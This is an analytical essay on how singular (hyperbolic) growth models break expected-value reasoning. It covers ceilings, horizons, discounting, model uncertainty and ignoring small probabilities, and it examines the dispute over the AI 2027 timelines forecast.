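A physical limit on growth is not a reason to expect slow growth soon. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that physical limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century, because the economy is too far from them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects the upper bound on software efficiency to be far above the efficiency of the human brain, and suggests that a software feedback loop could multiply effective training compute by a million within a decade.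 The limit is therefore high enough for hyperbolic growth to matter, but its value is too uncertain to use as a precise input to a moral calculation.

### The running example with a ceiling

Suppose A follows the hyperbola until it reaches M and then stays there. Each path now has a finite value on every date, so the expected value is finite too. As before, value equals A, r is 2, k is 0.02 and t* is equally likely to fall at any time between year 30 and year 70.

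By year 50, half the paths have passed their blow-up date. They are all at the ceiling and contribute 0.5M to the average. On the other paths, A is 50/(t* − 50), except that it has already reached M if t* is less than 50/M years away. Averaging over these paths gives the second term below, where log is the natural logarithm:

average of A in year 50 = 0.5M + 1.25(1 + log 0.4M)

For M = 1,000, the two terms are 500 and 8.7, which add up to about 509. For M = 1 million, they are 500,000 and 17.4, which add up to about 500,017.

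| Year | No ceiling | M = 1,000 | M = 1 million | M = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 30 | infinite | 9.6 | 18.2 | 35.5 |
| 31 | no value | 35 | 25,018 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| 50 | no value | 509 | 500,017 | 5 × 10^11 |
| 70 | no value | 1,000 | 1 million | 10^12 |

The ceiling deals well with the heavy tail. In year 30, before any path has passed its blow-up date, raising the ceiling M a billionfold less than quadruples the average. This is partly because r is 2. With Roodman's exponent of 1.55 for world output, the tail's contribution grows roughly as M^0.45, so each tenfold increase in M nearly triples it. By year 31, one in forty paths is at the ceiling, and from then on the average is close to M multiplied by the probability that a path is at the ceiling.

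An observer couldn't tell which column is right by watching the growth, because paths with ceilings of 1,000 and 1 million are identical until 18 days before t*.

The table also assumes that A reaches M and stays there, which a physical limit doesn't guarantee. If every path collapsed to zero on reaching M, the average in year 50 would be less than 9 for M = 1,000 and less than 18 for M = 1 million. So with a limit, the expected value is defined, but it could be anywhere between almost nothing and half of M.

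### Which conclusions survive a change of ceiling?

Some comparisons don't depend on M. Without a ceiling, the policy that eradicates a disease, which adds 1 to every outcome, tied with doing nothing. With a ceiling, the policy's expected value in year 50 is 510, against 509 for doing nothing, if M is 1,000, and 500,018 against 500,017 if M is 1 million. The policy is better by exactly 1 whatever M is, because the part of the expected value that depends on M is the same for both options and cancels.

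In general, let p be the difference between two options in the probability that A ends at the ceiling, and c the difference in everything else. If A ends at zero whenever it doesn't end at the ceiling, the first option's advantage is

pM + c

If p and c are both positive, the first option is better at every ceiling M. If p is positive and c is negative, the first option is better only when M is above −c/p.

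Suppose a policy loses 5 units of value but raises the chance of reaching the ceiling, M, by one percentage point. It is worth 0.01M − 5 more than doing nothing, so it is worthwhile whenever M is above 500. Anyone confident that the ceiling is higher than that can adopt the policy without knowing whether M is a thousand or a trillion. But if the alternative is a sure gain of 1,000, the policy is better only when M is above 100,500. The choice then depends heavily on the size of the ceiling, since the policy is worth 95 if M is 10,000 and 9,995 if M is 1 million.

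This suggests a test for any moral argument that uses a growth model with a singularity. The test is to repeat the whole calculation with several ceilings, from the lowest believable one to the highest, and trust only the rankings that stay the same. When the advantage has the form pM + c, the lowest and highest ceilings are enough, because a straight line can cross zero only once. Other formulas may cross more than once, so it is safer to try some ceilings in between.

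A ranking can pass the test even when the size of the advantage depends heavily on the ceiling. Suppose again that A measures the power of AI systems, and that this power does as much harm without human control as good with it. Raising the chance of control from 90 to 99 percent then adds 18 percent of the average of A. This is an improvement at every ceiling, but its value in year 50 is 92 units if M is 1,000 and about 90,000 if M is 1 million. The calculation therefore supports making AI safer but doesn't show how much a government should spend on it.

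Jones's model gives a more realistic trial. Suppose the AI either kills everyone at once or immediately raises consumption to a ceiling, where it stays. With the same discounting and value of life as before, these are the highest extinction risks worth taking:

| Consumption rises to | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times today's | 46% | 7.1% |
| 1 million times | 65% | 7.1% |
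| 1 trillion times | 79% | 7.1% |
| No ceiling | 100% | 7.1% |

The ceiling makes a large difference with log utility (γ = 1) but no visible difference with γ = 2, because utility is then so close to its maximum. A planner with log utility would reject a 50 percent risk if the ceiling were 1,000 and accept it if the ceiling were 1 million, so that verdict fails the test. The verdict on a 5 percent risk passes under both utility functions. A 10 percent risk is acceptable with γ = 1 and unacceptable with γ = 2 at every ceiling in the table, so the disagreement comes from the choice of utility function, and a better estimate of the physical limit wouldn't settle it.

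The test needs a ceiling on value, but the estimates for AI are ceilings on effective compute. If value were proportional to effective compute, the ceiling on value for software alone would range from 10^9 to 10^15. If each tenfold increase in compute added the same amount of value, the ceiling would range from 9 to 15, and hardly any ranking would depend on where in that range it fell. Deciding how compute translates into value can therefore matter more than further research on the limits of chips.

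### Tiny probabilities of reaching a huge ceiling

A finite ceiling can still be so high that remote possibilities determine the decision. If M is 10^12, a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching it has the same expected value as a sure gain of 1,000. With the 4 × 10^40 people that Sandberg and Manheim imagine in the galaxy, raising the probability of such a future by 1 in 10^37 would be worth 4,000 lives, more than certainly saving 1,000 people today. A ceiling does guarantee that some probability is small enough to ignore, which an infinite prize does not. But someone who finds it absurd to pursue an infinite prize at any odds is unlikely to accept pursuing a finite one at odds of 1 in 10^37.

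Testing several ceilings doesn't prevent a small chance of enormous growth from outweighing a sure gain. If the plausible ceilings run from 10^9 to 10^15, a one-in-100,000 chance of reaching the ceiling has a higher expected value than a sure gain of 1,000, whichever ceiling is used.

Sandberg and Manheim propose a minimum probability, below which a chance shouldn't count. They imagine Robert, who turns down a guaranteed dollar for a 1 in 10^100 chance of $100 billion. If he won, he could never gather enough evidence to believe it, because a forged bank statement or a delusion would always be more likely. They find it absurd to choose something one could never believe had happened. This argument is doubtful, because people can sensibly avoid a risk of dying in their sleep even though they would never learn that they had died. The proposed minimum is also too low to be useful, because every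 probability in this debate is far above it. They generously allow evidence as strong as the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, which puts the minimum at about 1 in 10^(4.3 × 10^122).

Defenders of arguments about vast futures have two main replies. One is that the alternatives to recklessness that Beckstead and Thomas describe are even worse. The other is that the probabilities are not tiny. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that they may not be small enough for the worry to apply, at least for society as a whole. The second reply is persuasive for decisions like the one Jones describes, where the extinction risk is 1 percent a year. It is weaker for a single donor, whose gift might change the probability of survival by one part in a trillion.

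At that scale, knowing the ceiling wouldn't help much, because nobody can estimate the tiny changes in probability that matter. If M is 10^15, a gift that raises the chance of reaching the ceiling by one in a trillion is worth 1,000 units, and one that lowers it by as much does 1,000 units of harm. Knowing M doesn't help a donor who can't tell which effect a gift will have, and a higher ceiling only makes a mistake more harmful. So the test should vary the probabilities as well. If plausible estimates of how much a policy raises the chance of reaching the ceiling run from 0.1 to 2 percentage points, and the policy sacrifices 5 units, it is worthwhile for every M above 5,000. If the plausible range includes a small reduction, no ceiling is high enough to make the policy safe to recommend.

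## Is it enough to stop the calculation at a finite date?

A calculation that counts value only up to some horizon, such as year 29 in the running example, doesn't need a ceiling on A, as long as the horizon comes before A could blow up. The table gives the total value up to various horizons, with value equal to A and r = 2 as before.

| Horizon | Total if t* is year 50 | Average total if t* is between years 30 and 70 |
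|---|---|---|
| Year 20 | 26 | 28 |
| Year 29 | 43 | 54 |
| Year 30 | 46 | 60 |
| Year 31 | 48 | infinite |
| Year 49 | 196 | infinite |
| Year 50 | infinite | infinite |

When t* is uncertain, the calculation has to stop by year 30. By year 31, one path in forty has blown up with an infinite total, so the average total is infinite too. The average total up to year 30 is finite, even though the average of A at year 30 is infinite, because that average is infinite only at the final instant.

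Being certain that humanity will end by a fixed date, which Cotton-Barratt mentioned alongside a finite universe, therefore doesn't help on its own if A can blow up sooner. Ord adds in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that an expected value can be infinite even if nothing blows up and humanity is certain to end, for example if the chance of surviving to year t falls only as 1/t. In Roodman's stochastic model, no cutoff date is safe, because there is some chance of an explosion before any future date.

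### Why discounting doesn't remove the infinity

Economists usually give later years less weight instead of ignoring them. At a discount rate of ρ, a unit of value in year t counts as e^(−ρt) units today. Year 50 has a weight of 0.22 at 3 percent a year and 0.007 at 10 percent. Both weights are above zero, so an infinite value in year 50 is still infinite after discounting.

The total is also infinite if we add up only the finite values before year 50. Without discounting, the stretch from year 49 to year 49.9 adds 115, and so does the stretch from 49.9 to 49.99 and each one after it, though each is a tenth as long as the last. Discounting at 10 percent a year reduces each stretch's contribution to about 0.8, and discounting at 50 percent reduces it to about two billionths, but there are infinitely many stretches, so the total is still infinite.

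Discounting gives exponential growth a finite total value if the discount rate is above the growth rate. If A starts at 1 and grows at 2 percent a year, then at a discount rate of 3 percent its total value over an endless future is 1/(0.03 − 0.02) = 100. But the growth rate of a hyperbola eventually exceeds any fixed discount rate. In the running example, the growth rate is 1/(50 − t), which passes 3 percent in year 17, 10 percent in year 40 and 50 percent in year 48.

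Slower growth is even easier to discount. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether our influence on the future fades faster than the future's importance grows. In one of Tarsney's models, people settle space and the potential value of civilisation grows as the cube of time. If our influence fades by a constant percentage each year, however small, the fading eventually outpaces this growth and the total is finite.

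| How value grows | Discount rate that makes the total finite |
|---|---|
| As the cube of time | any rate above zero |
| Exponentially | any rate above the growth rate |
| Hyperbolically, r of 2 or less | none |
| Hyperbolically, r above 2 | none needed up to t*, but no values after it |

The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1960 that we have to discount future value because the sum would otherwise be infinite. Ord answers that even exponential discounting fails unless something stops value from growing exponentially. The other usual reasons for discounting don't help with a singularity either. One is impatience, but Ord cites experiments in which people care little about when others receive a benefit. Another is that humanity may not survive to enjoy later benefits, but a 1 percent annual risk of extinction still leaves a 61 percent chance of reaching year 50.

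One kind of discount factor does fall to zero at t*. With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/A, so in the running example, a promise of one dollar a year until year 50 is worth $25 today. This is a sensible way to value small gifts to people who are becoming enormously rich, but it doesn't measure how good it is that they become rich, which is what the moral arguments are about.

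### Adding up value as far as t*

The calculation could also stop exactly at t*. To find the total up to that date, it is easier to add up value by the level of A than by year. A spends a time of da/(ka^r) between the levels a and a + da. If u(a) is the value per year at level a, then

total up to t* = ∫ u(a)/(ka^r) da, from today's A to infinity

When value equals A, the integral is finite only if r is greater than 2. Starting from A = 1, it then equals 1/((r − 2)k). For k = 0.02, this is 50 at r = 3 and 500 at r = 2.1, and it grows without limit as r falls toward 2.

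When value is the logarithm of A, the total is finite for every r above 1, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any power. The total is 1/((r − 1)²k), and since t* is 1/((r − 1)k) years away, log A averages 1/(r − 1) until then. In the running example the average is 1, so the total over 50 years is 50. Adding the 6 units a year that make life worth living in Jones's version brings the total to 350. It would be 300 if consumption never grew, so growth all the way to infinity raises total utility before t* by only a sixth.

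Neither total includes anything after t*, so a world where everyone dies in year 51 and a world where everyone flourishes for a billion years both score 350.

Stopping at t* also distorts comparisons when t* is uncertain. With the same k and the same logarithmic utility, a path that blows up in year 30 scores 225 and one that blows up in year 70 scores 466. The later explosion scores about twice as high mainly because the calculation counts 40 more years. To compare the paths fairly, we need a value for years 30 to 70 on the path that blows up first, and the equation doesn't give one.

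### Bringing the explosion forward by a year

Whether to hasten or delay an explosion is one of the main practical questions people want these models to answer. Ord analyses this question by drawing the value of humanity per year as a curve that ends at some date τ. The total value of the future is the area under the curve. An *advancement* shifts the whole curve to the left, so that everything happens, say, a year earlier.

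If the end date stays fixed, we skip one year at today's level and add one at the final level. The net gain is roughly v_τ − v₀, where v₀ is value per year now and v_τ is value per year at the end. If the end date also comes a year earlier, we skip a year at today's level and gain nothing, so the change is about −v₀. Forethought compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, since the great songs come sooner but there is one song fewer.

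The next table applies this to the running example with t* known to be 50. In the rows with a ceiling, A is assumed to stay at M until the end.

| End of the calculation | Gain if the end date is fixed | Gain if the end also comes a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Year 40 | 4.3 | −1.0 |
| Year 48 | 34 | −1.0 |
| Year 49 | infinite | −1.0 |
| Year 50 or later, no ceiling | undefined | undefined |
| Long after year 50, M = 1,000 | 999 | −1.0 |
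| Long after year 50, M = 1 million | 999,999 | −1.0 |

The gain in the third row is infinite because the advanced path blows up in year 49 and the original doesn't. Ord's approximation would put this gain at 49, but it holds only when value changes slowly near both ends of the curve. The approach also assumes that the original curve continues past its end date, so that the extra year can come from there, but a hyperbola that ends at t* has no continuation.

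With a ceiling of M and a fixed end date, the gain is almost exactly one year at M, however long the plateau lasts. The ceiling makes the gain finite, but its size depends entirely on M and on what brings humanity to an end. Forethought lists the death of the Sun and natural catastrophes among the causes whose timing would not depend on progress, and nuclear war and exhausted resources among those that progress could bring forward.

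Even when the cause is uncertain, the two cases don't cancel out. If M is 1,000 and there is even a 1 percent chance that the end date is fixed, the expected gain from going faster is 0.01 × 1,000 − 1, or about 9. Going faster therefore has the higher expected value unless people are nearly certain that the end would move too. But this calculation assumes that going faster doesn't change the chance of reaching the plateau.

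Suppose instead that going a year faster adds a probability p of extinction before the plateau, which would otherwise last T years. The extra year adds about M in value, and the extra risk reduces expected value by about pMT. Going faster is therefore worthwhile only if p is below 1/T. If the plateau would last a million years, an added risk of more than one in a million is too much. Because M cancels, this threshold is the same for any high ceiling, and the important unknown is how long the plateau would last. Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years follows the same logic.

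Ord also considers a permanent speed-up, where everything happens 1 percent faster from now on. In the running example, this moves t* from year 50 to year 49.5, so with a ceiling and a fixed end date it is worth only about half a year at M. But if humanity's end also comes 1 percent sooner, a million-year future becomes almost 10,000 years shorter. Ord suspects that many apparent speed-ups only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. Agriculture, for instance, arose independently in at least five parts of the world.

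A delay is the reverse of an advancement. Suppose a one-year pause doesn't change the risk. If the end date is fixed, the pause loses about a year at level M, but if the end is also delayed by a year, the pause gains a year at today's level.

### Threshold dates

A model with a singularity is also useful for questions that don't require adding up the value it predicts. The most important is when A will pass a given threshold. In the running example, A reaches 10 in year 45 and 1,000 about 18 days before year 50. These dates don't depend on what happens at t*, as long as growth follows the curve up to the threshold.

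The dates when A reaches given levels also have finite averages, even when the levels do not. If t* is equally likely to fall at any time between years 30 and 70, A reaches 10 between years 25 and 65, and on average in year 45. The expected value of A in year 45 is infinite.

Stopping at a finite date can be enough to make a decision. Suppose society needs safety standards before A reaches 10, and developing them takes 15 years. Starting in year 10 guarantees they will be ready in time, whereas starting in year 20 gives a 75 percent chance. To decide how much to pay for the earlier start, society must still judge how bad it would be to miss the deadline.

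The same approach applies to Roodman's model. The researcher Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that output more than doubles within four years. On Roodman's median path, output doubles between about 2037 and 2040, which suggests transformative AI around 2037. This estimate does not depend on the blow-up itself, which comes ten years later. It is weak for other reasons: the model contains no AI, and in recent decades its predicted blow-up date has kept getting later as new output figures arrived.

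High thresholds are less informative than they look. In the running example, A passes 1,000 and 1 million within the same three weeks, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which level matters. But the crossing date is then nearly the same as the blow-up date, t*, so any error in t* carries over in full. A dispute in 2025 centred on this problem.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. An accompanying model predicted when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do everything a leading AI company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply.

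One version of the model extrapolates the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of software task they can complete with a given success rate. (This is unrelated to the horizon of a moral calculation.) A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The evaluation group METR had found that time horizons were doubling every few months. The model starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In its faster-than-exponential version, which has a weight of 45 percent, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. This corresponds to an r of about 1.15 in the notation used here. The doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... = 45 months in total, after which the time horizon is infinite.

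In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the computational physicist titotal points out that the formula for this curve gives a complex number for the time horizon in 2030. The blow-up date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 percent reduction. So under this formula, AI systems that could manage only a nanosecond of work today would still become superhuman coders before the end of 2029, even if that required doing tasks that take a trillion years.

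Lifland and colleagues reply in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. They think greater capability makes doublings easier, so a much weaker AI would have slower doublings. The equation supports this, because keeping the first doubling time at 4.5 months while reducing A means increasing k. With k unchanged, lowering the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds puts the blow-up about 163 years away instead of 45 months.

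They also defend the infinity itself. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because it would not start to fail at any length. titotal doubts this. Even thousand-year tasks would call for an extremely powerful AI, and an infinite time horizon, taken literally, would mean completing a task that no person could finish in any finite time. They reply to titotal that the AI only has to manage every task that people can do. Even if they are right, the infinity doesn't create a problem for moral reasoning. Like the infinite time between failures of a perfectly reliable machine, it describes how well the AI performs, and the benefits of such an AI could be finite.

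titotal's stronger criticism concerns the shape of the curve. Two faster-than-exponential curves with three adjustable parameters each fit METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One becomes infinite by 2030, and the other gives a time horizon of a few months at that date. One of the AI 2027 forecasters thought six weeks would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Lifland set the threshold at ten years. The finite curve has passed the lower threshold by 2030 but is still far from the higher one. A threshold date can therefore depend on the assumed curve almost as much as an expected value does, if the threshold is far beyond the data.

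Lifland and his colleagues agree that many curves fit the data. They rely more on the argument that planning and correcting mistakes help with every long task, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. On reflection, they thought they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight. Other corrections, including a fix for a bug that titotal's work exposed, moved Lifland's median date in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029.

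Their replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original did. It also adds a ceiling, with progress levelling off at "the limits of intelligence". The date still depended on the assumed curve. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to exponential growth in time horizons delayed it by five years, to 2034, but an exponential with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gave 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

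Forecasters can get such dates without a singularity. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) leaves out faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons and assumes that AI never fully automates the research. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because people disagreed so much about the curve, and came to prefer measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed and that full automation corresponded to twenty times normal speed. The excess over normal speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 21 months if it doubles every five months.

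This method, the old one and an extrapolation of AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement is some evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on the singular curve, although the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously biased them. Such forecasts can also be checked before the predicted dates arrive. By mid-2026, the group judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in its original story.

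### Is every horizon arbitrary?

People can use a threshold date to work out how long they have to prepare, but to judge whether the explosion would be good, they need to add up value. Critics can fairly ask why the sum should stop on one date rather than another, since the choice can determine whether a policy seems worthwhile. Suppose a policy sacrifices 20 units of value now and brings the explosion in the running example forward by a year. The gains outweigh the sacrifice if the calculation runs past year 47, but not if it stops earlier.

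Ord avoids this by treating the end date as a variable and finding the cut-off beyond which one option becomes better than another. Here the cut-off is year 47, and people can then argue about whether later years should count. But the method can't show which option is better in the very long run if the curve ends in year 50.

Some decisions have a natural horizon. Lifland and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who mainly needs to know how likely AI is to transform the profession before the degree has paid off. Limiting concern to people now alive can still put the horizon far beyond t*, because in Bostrom's calculation those people could live for 1,400 years.

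A calculation that stops in year 29 can't test the longtermist claim about effects in the far future. Tarsney sometimes uses "far future" to mean anything more than 1,000 years away, and stopping so early means assuming that effects that distant don't count.

A better reason to stop using the curve early is that it becomes unreliable. As a rule of thumb, the AI Futures Project expects a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted, and says it wouldn't confidently extrapolate the trend in time horizons for thirty years. This limits how far to trust a model, but it is no reason to stop caring about what happens afterwards. The calculation can follow the curve up to a chosen date and then use separate estimates of what might come next.

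For example, suppose two policies both follow the running example to year 40, when A is 5. After that, civilisation has a 1 percent chance of collapsing under the careful policy and a 10 percent chance under the reckless one. If it doesn't collapse, it reaches a plateau that lasts 1,000 years. The policies tie if the calculation stops in year 40, but if it continues, the careful policy is ahead by 90 expected years at the plateau, however high the plateau is. Even if the reckless policy reached the plateau a year sooner, it would make up only about one of those years.

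## Does uncertainty about the model remove the infinity or spread it?

Nobody is certain that growth follows a hyperbola, so the singular model should get only part of the weight in a moral calculation. But if value has no maximum, one model with an infinite expected value and any weight above zero makes the average over all the models infinite.

### Averaging over models

Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that A will level off at 10 by year 30 and gives the other 1 percent to the running example, where t* is equally likely to fall at any time between year 30 and year 70. The first model adds 9.9 to the expected value for year 30. In the singular model, each doubling of A adds 0.87 to the average. The 1 percent weight cuts this to 0.0087, but there are infinitely many doublings, so the total is still infinite.

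A weight of one in a billion would give the same result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out in 2012 that anyone who gives the St Petersburg game even the smallest chance of being on offer faces an infinite expected value. Undefined expectations spread in the same way, and Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that they may affect every choice we make. Climate economists found that doubt about one parameter inside a model can also have this effect.

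Giving the singular model a small weight makes the infinity more remote. With a weight of 1 percent, A has to double about 115 times, to above 10^34, before that model adds 1 to the average for year 30. Almost any ceiling would keep that contribution small. Paths that have passed t* matter much more. By year 50 they have 0.5 percent of the total probability, so if they are all at a ceiling of M, they add 0.005M. That is 5 if M is 1,000, but 5 billion if M is 1 trillion.

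Averaging the growth exponents produces a model that matches none of the possibilities under consideration. Suppose r is 1 with 99 percent probability and 1.55 with 1 percent, with k = 0.02 and A = 1 today. If r is 1, A grows exponentially but stays finite at every date. If r is 1.55, A becomes infinite in about year 91. The average exponent is 1.0055, which would put the blow-up about 9,100 years away.

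One could also give the singular model a range of probabilities, say from zero to 1 percent, instead of a single one. The expected value is then finite at zero and infinite at 1 percent. This permits people to ignore the singular model without settling whether they should.

Averaging works much better with bounded utility. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth at most 7, so a model with 1 percent of the weight adds at most 0.07. If nothing is worse than death, which counts as zero, the missing outcomes after t* can't change the result by more than that either. So an option that is better by more than about 0.07 under the other model stays better, whatever happens in the singular one. Raising today's consumption by 7.5 percent would be worth about 0.07. But the bound applies to each person's utility, so it doesn't help if the number of people is unbounded.

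### Doubt that grows with A

A fixed weight of 1 percent is a crude way to express doubt, because it treats the model as equally reliable at every level of A. A better approach starts from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who ask what to conclude from a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

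P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's estimate.

Such flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one isotope of lithium. A particle collider in New York ran for five years on a safety argument that treated the Earth's survival as evidence that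 such collisions are safe, but didn't account for the fact that nobody could have observed anything else.

Doubt about an argument raises a tiny probability and lowers one close to 1. The singular model implies that A is certain to pass every level by t*, so doubt about the model makes high levels less likely. How much we doubt the model should also depend on the level. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features precisely enough for its purpose. A growth curve may be adequate for predicting when A reaches 50 but useless for predicting whether it reaches a trillion.

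To see how much difference this makes, suppose that A starts at 1 and that growth has a chance of a^(−s) of continuing past level a. The exponent s measures how fast confidence in the curve falls. If s = 1, each tenfold rise in the level cuts the chance by a factor of ten, and if s = 2, by a factor of a hundred. Suppose also that A stays at whatever level it has reached when growth stops. After t*, every path has stopped somewhere, so the chance that A is above a is a^(−s). As before, integrating that chance over all levels gives the average:

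average of A after t* = 1 + ∫ a^(−s) da, from 1 to infinity

The 1 is the contribution from levels below the starting point, which A is certain to exceed. The integral is finite only if s is above 1, and the average is then s/(s − 1). This average is 2 for s = 2, 11 for s = 1.1 and 101 for s = 1.01.

The next table also shows what happens if growth can't pass some hard limit in any case.

| s | Chance of passing 1 million | Average, limit of 1,000 | Average, limit of 1 trillion | Average, no limit |
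|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 62 | 2 million | infinite |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 7.9 | 29 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1 billion | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 trillion | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When s is well above 1, the hard limit matters little, because growth will almost certainly stop long before reaching it. When s is 0.5, the average grows roughly as the square root of the limit, so it still depends heavily on the limit.

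The condition is easier to meet on dates before any path could have passed t*, or at the first moment when one could. Very high levels are then unlikely because A spends little time at them before blowing up, and because growth may already have stopped. The chance that A exceeds a falls as a^(−(r − 1 + s)), so the average is finite if r + s is above 2. With Roodman's exponent of 1.55 for world output, any s above 0.45 is enough. But once some paths have passed t*, s has to be above 1, whatever r is.

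### What evidence is there about s?

Model uncertainty can therefore remove the infinity only for someone whose confidence in the curve falls fast enough as the curve rises. The dispute is now about what to believe about ceilings, especially how likely very high ones are.

The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Applying this rule shows how hard these beliefs are to pin down. Suppose a hyperbolic trend has lasted 50 years and would blow up in another 50. Applied to years, the rule gives the trend roughly an even chance of reaching t*, so growth has at least that chance of passing any level, which amounts to s = 0. Applied to levels, the rule means that A always has an even chance of doubling again, which makes s exactly 1. The average is infinite either way, though the rule wasn't meant for such extremes.

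A forecaster could instead start from estimates of physical limits. Forethought's range for improvements in AI software runs from 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12. If that is a 95 percent range and the probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of very high ceilings falls faster than any power of a, so the average is finite. But that average is about 5 × 10^14, or 500 times the midpoint. If the range were twice as wide on the same scale, from 10^6 to 10^18, the average would be about 6 × 10^22, far above the top of the range. So even beliefs that easily meet the condition can give an average that depends mostly on ceilings the forecaster considers very unlikely.

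Sandberg and Manheim concede that any remaining doubt about physical limits brings the infinity back. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that growth has no ceiling, the chance of passing level a is at least one in a million, however high a is.

Uncertainty about s has a similar effect. Tarsney (2018) notes in *Exceeding Expectations* that a mixture of distributions always inherits the heaviest tail among them. Suppose someone assigns 99 percent probability to s = 3 and 1 percent to s = 0.9. The average is then infinite, and for any level above about 9, most of the chance of exceeding it comes from the s = 0.9 case.

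Evidence about growth is unlikely to settle the matter, because paths with different high ceilings look the same until A gets close to one of them. Tarsney describes a comparable problem in cosmology. One reasonable starting assumption about the curvature of space implies that the chance of a finite universe having a volume above V falls as V^(−2/3), which corresponds to s = 2/3. Astronomers can't measure curvature precisely enough to tell an extremely large universe from an even larger one, so their observations can't make this probability fall any faster.

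### Ignoring small probabilities

One proposed solution is to ignore remote possibilities. The naturalist Buffon suggested this for the St Petersburg game in 1777. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within a day, although the chance is about 1 in 10,000, and concluded that people may disregard any probability that small. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a modern version, in which the threshold can differ from one decision to the next. He argues that no rule of rational choice can require infinite precision. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for treating very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake.

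In year 30 of the running example, with no doubt about the model, this works quite well. The chance that A exceeds 12,500 is 1 in 10,000, and leaving out everything above that level reduces the average from infinity to 11.5. A threshold of one in a million would give 17.3, so the exact threshold makes little difference. The threshold matters much more with r = 1.55, where each tenfold reduction in it eventually multiplies the average by more than six.

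The result depends on how one groups the outcomes, which is a serious difficulty. There are 14,610 days between year 30 and year 70, so the chance that t* falls on any particular day is below Buffon's threshold. Someone who lists the possible blow-up dates by day would therefore ignore all of them, but would ignore none if they were listed by year. Shuffling a pack of cards raises the same problem, since every possible order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67 and one of them must come up. The calculation for year 30 avoids the problem by ignoring a whole range of high values at once, but this approach needs a rule for choosing the range.

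Ignoring small probabilities can also make people predictably reverse their choices. Imagine a ticket that wins an enormous prize if a coin lands heads and a 1-in-8,000 draw then succeeds. The chance of winning is 1 in 16,000, so someone who follows Buffon would sell the ticket for a cent. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1 in 8,000, which is above Buffon's threshold, and the same person would pay a fortune to get the ticket back.

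According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yoaav Isaacs showed that Smith's version, together with another principle Smith accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Another problem is that it permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to, so someone who counts them all and stakes everything on the St Petersburg game is not irrational by this standard.

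These proposals also face Beckstead and Thomas's choice between timid, reckless and non-transitive theories. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, goes further and argues that nobody can consistently satisfy, in full generality, the intuition that tiny chances of vast gains shouldn't outweigh a sure good.

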